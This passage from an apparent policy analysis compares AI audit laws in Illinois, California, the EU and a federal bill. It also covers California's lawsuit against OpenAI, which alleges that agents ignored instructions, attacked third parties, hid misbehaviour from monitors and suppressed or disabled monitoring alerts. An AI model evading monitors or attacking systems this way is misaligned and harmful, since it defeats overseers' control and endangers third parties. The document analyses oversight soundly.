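How much such an audit would reveal about the coding agent depends on how the company writes its framework. The framework must cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The auditor can count late reviews if the framework contains the five conditions, but may have nothing to count if it promises only to "monitor internal use in proportion to risk". The company has a reason to choose the vaguer wording, because breaking a specific promise could now lead to a fine. The company can also loosen the framework at any time if it publishes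 the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The act does not define "substantially" or "material". In the earlier example where all five of a month's deviations fell in permissions sessions, an auditor might call the overall rate of 0.05% substantial compliance, despite the 5% rate in the most dangerous sessions. The act doesn't require the auditor to publish either figure. The act is also aimed at harms that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage, while an insurer with a $100 million policy on the agent would care about many smaller incidents.

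The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, but the developer may require the auditor to work on site and may restrict copying and note-taking. These limits are reasonable for a document about unreleased models. But a ban on notes would make it very hard to recalculate hundreds of waiting times from the review queue or to let a second team check the results. The act provides no procedure for settling a dispute over these limits.

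Employees may tell the auditor less than it needs to know. The act protects staff who report serious dangers or violations to the state, to federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, but not those who report them to the auditor. It also covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer who told the auditor about the emergency override might meet neither condition.

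Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions itself, for reasons that include protecting trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, and must describe and justify them as far as it safely can. Even the attorney general receives a redacted copy. The act gives the auditor no right to comment publicly on the redactions, which METR can do at Anthropic. It also sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so a developer could hire its auditor in December 2028 and receive the report well into 2029.

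The penalties are the same as New York's, and they apply both to skipping the audit and to breaking the framework. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit that tests adherence with any rigour costs at least $1 million, so a developer that skipped its first audit might pay no more in fines than it saved. The fine is also a weak deterrent against breaking the framework. If the auditor has a 20% chance of detecting a violation, the expected cost of a $1 million fine is $200,000, which is too little to offset the gain from a violation worth more than that. The published report may worry a developer more, because customers and insurers can react to it.

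The developer chooses and pays its auditor. The fee can't depend on the result, and neither party may have a "financial interest" in the other. That clearly rules out owning shares, but it's unclear under the act whether it also rules out a business partnership like the one between Anthropic and Accenture. The act also doesn't require anyone to assign auditors at random or repeat part of their work. Pollution auditors in Gujarat worked on similar terms before the experiment, and many of them falsified their readings.

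The requirement could still matter well beyond Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers offer their models nationwide.

### California's rules for auditors

California passed two laws about auditors in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls SB 813 a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), directs a state agency to develop criteria by 2028 for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations", but states that no developer has to hire one or undergo an audit.

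The law gives developers a modest incentive to be audited. If somebody sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that it was audited under a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier draft of the law would have created a commission to publish minimum compliance standards and more demanding safety standards.

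AB 1405 regulates auditors. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law, starting in 2029. Auditors must report whether the company "implemented and adhered to internal safety standards and protocols" within the audit's scope, anything in scope that they did not assess, and any important gaps in access. If a developer commissioned an audit of its SB 53 framework, these rules would probably apply. But the auditor gives the report to the company, which does not have to publish it.

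The independence rules are stricter than those in Illinois. An auditor can't take on an audit if a financial, business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement, and it can't evaluate controls that it designed. The White House accord has no such rule. Individual auditors must wait 12 months before auditing work they had material responsibility for as employees of the company. They can't seek or accept a job there during the audit, but they can accept one the day after it ends. An earlier draft would have made them wait a year.

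Licensed accountants who follow their own profession's standards count as meeting the independence rules. The independence of accounting firms therefore depends largely on how well those standards handle consulting work for an AI company.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. It presumes systemic risk in any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers who break these rules up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

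The details are in a Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply. Under its Safety and Security chapter, signatories write a framework, implement it and give it to the Commission's AI Office. They publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The chapter separates adequacy from adherence more clearly than the American laws do. At least once a year, a signatory must assess whether its framework is still adequate and whether it has followed the framework, including any non-adherence and the reasons for it. But the company makes this assessment itself. The chapter usually requires outside evaluators for testing models, though a signatory may go without them if it searches and finds nobody qualified. The AI Office can investigate a developer and appoint independent experts to help, but not on a fixed annual schedule.

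The laws compare as follows:

| Law | Who is covered | Must a developer publish a framework? | Must it follow the framework? | Must an outsider check adherence? | What becomes public | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Developers above 10^26 calculations and $500 million in revenue | Yes | Yes | No | Framework; reports on new models | $1 million per violation |
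| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much the same | Yes | Yes | No | Much the same | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (framework and audits from 2028) | Same as California | Yes | Yes | Yes, every year | Also a redacted audit report and summary | $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 (criteria by 2028) | Auditors seeking state designation | No | No | No | Criteria for designation | Loss of designation |
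| California AB 1405 (from 2029) | Auditors of compliance with state law | No | No | No, but an auditor must report on it where in scope | Register of auditors | Removal from the register; referral to the attorney general |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (in force) | Developers of models with systemic risk | Summary only, where needed | Yes, if it signed the code | No, it assesses itself every year | Summaries, where needed | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

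### The FRONTIER Act bill

Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that two Republican House members proposed a federal version, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July, with a Democrat among the cosponsors. The bill would set national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk, with requirements that vary by the size of the developer. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

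A senior OpenAI executive endorsed a plan to make AI companies submit their technology to third-party safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI gives up little by supporting mandatory audits if Illinois is going to require them anyway, and a single national audit would be cheaper than several state ones. Its support is still useful because, having publicly asked for audits, OpenAI will find it harder to argue later that they are unworkable.

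The bill's sponsors want to avoid having different rules in each state, so a federal law might replace the one in Illinois. Illinois plans to let developers comply by following a federal law instead, but only if that law requires audits at least roughly as strict as its own. If Congress overrode state laws and required less, the Illinois audits might never take place.

### A precedent from online platforms

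The EU's Digital Services Act governs how online platforms handle illegal content, advertising and wider risks to society. Under Article 37, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor assesses whether the company met its legal duties and kept any commitments it made under a code of conduct.

The Act's terms are stricter than those in Illinois. The auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. The auditor's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If it is anything other than "positive", the company has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't. The company must later publish the audit report and its response.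 The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act.

Large accounting firms wrote most of the first reports, which came out in late 2024. Many of the overall opinions were negative, but failing a single duty can be enough to make them so. A reader therefore has to read the findings on each duty to tell a minor lapse from a serious one.

Some auditors also declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. Their caution is understandable, but it left readers without an independent view where they most wanted one. Other duties depend on words such as "timely" and "diligent", and auditors often judged these against benchmarks the company had supplied. Critics said that companies were in effect setting their own tests, and that auditors had checked whether a risk assessment existed more thoroughly than whether it was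 any good.

The audits have not replaced the regulator's own investigations. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million after an investigation it had opened two years earlier, before the first audit reports were published.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's suit against OpenAI is an example of enforcement without a routine audit. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November 2026, four months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. His office had sent the company an investigative subpoena in October. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, one under the state's unfair competition law and one for public nuisance. Both rest on general laws older than SB 53.

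According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta alleges as part of the case that OpenAI's public promises about safety and security are deceptive. He claims that the company developed and tested models that ignore instructions, hide their misbehaviour from monitors and attack third parties. To decide whether the promises were deceptive, a court would have to compare them with OpenAI's conduct, much as an auditor compares a protocol with the records.

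The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK stresses that these are self-reported cases, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. In one alleged incident in June, OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites.

In the complaint, Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This point matters more to an auditor of the coding agent, because an agent with that ability could break the protocol's second condition by itself, without a careless or dishonest employee. The auditor should therefore check that the daily job that looks for unread sessions runs on a system the agent can't alter.

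OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the attack OpenAI has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. These steps may well reduce future risk, but they don't address the claim that OpenAI's earlier statements were misleading. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

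Bonta wants the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, so the total depends on what the court counts as one violation. If it counted 80 incidents, each of the two named defendants would owe $200,000. If it counted every customer who read a misleading statement, and there were a million of them, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion.

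### Objections to mandatory audits

One objection is that a legal mandate would freeze immature standards. Suppose a law required every company to use a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning. If new model designs made that reasoning uninformative, companies would still have to pay for the monitor, and auditors would still confirm that it was switched on, even though it no longer worked.

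The Illinois act largely avoids this problem because it lists topics that a framework must address and lets the developer choose the safeguards. The invented company could replace its monitor, update its framework and have the auditor test the new monitor. The act also refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which can change without a new law. SB 813 requires California's agency to review its criteria regularly.

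The objection is stronger when applied to the auditors' methods. Brundage and colleagues placed the best practice of early 2026 at their lowest assurance level. If the first Illinois audits rely mainly on interviews and policy documents, that could become the generally accepted method. Later auditors who wanted to read session logs would then have to persuade developers to allow more than the law seemed to require. Illinois could reduce this risk by issuing guidance before 2028 on which records auditors should test.

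Another objection is that mandatory audits create false assurance, because readers assume that a report required by law is thorough. In the earlier insurance example, a clean report from an independent auditor lowered the insurer's estimate of the yearly risk to 0.203%. If that auditor is as lenient as the insurer expects the company's own team to be, the risk is 0.548%, and the insurer charges little more than a third of what it should.

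Supporters can reply that false assurance exists without audits too, since companies already say they follow their frameworks and few outsiders can check. A bad audit is worse than none only if it makes people more confident than the company's own statement would. A one-line verdict of substantial compliance could easily do that. It is less likely if the report lists what the auditor did not examine, as AB 1405 requires, and describes the methods and the information reviewed, as Illinois requires. But an insurer would have to read past the summary to see these details, and would still have no independent measure of how often auditors make mistakes. A state could provide one by repeating a sample of each auditor's tests and publishing the error rate.

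A mandate may also make companies less candid. A voluntary reviewer can promise to keep a problem private while the company fixes it, but a report under the Illinois act goes to the official who can sue, so managers may tell staff to say as little as possible. States could give companies credit for problems they report and fix themselves, as long as deliberate breaches don't qualify. The Illinois act already allows something close to this, because fines depend on the violation's severity.

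Cost is a weaker objection to the Illinois law. The law exempts companies that earn $500 million or less a year, so a $1 million audit would cost a covered developer less than 0.2% of its yearly revenue. The supply of auditors could be a bigger problem. Illinois requires auditors to have employed or contracted people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and such people are scarce. If every covered developer needs an audit in the same year, the states may have to accept late reports or less qualified auditors.
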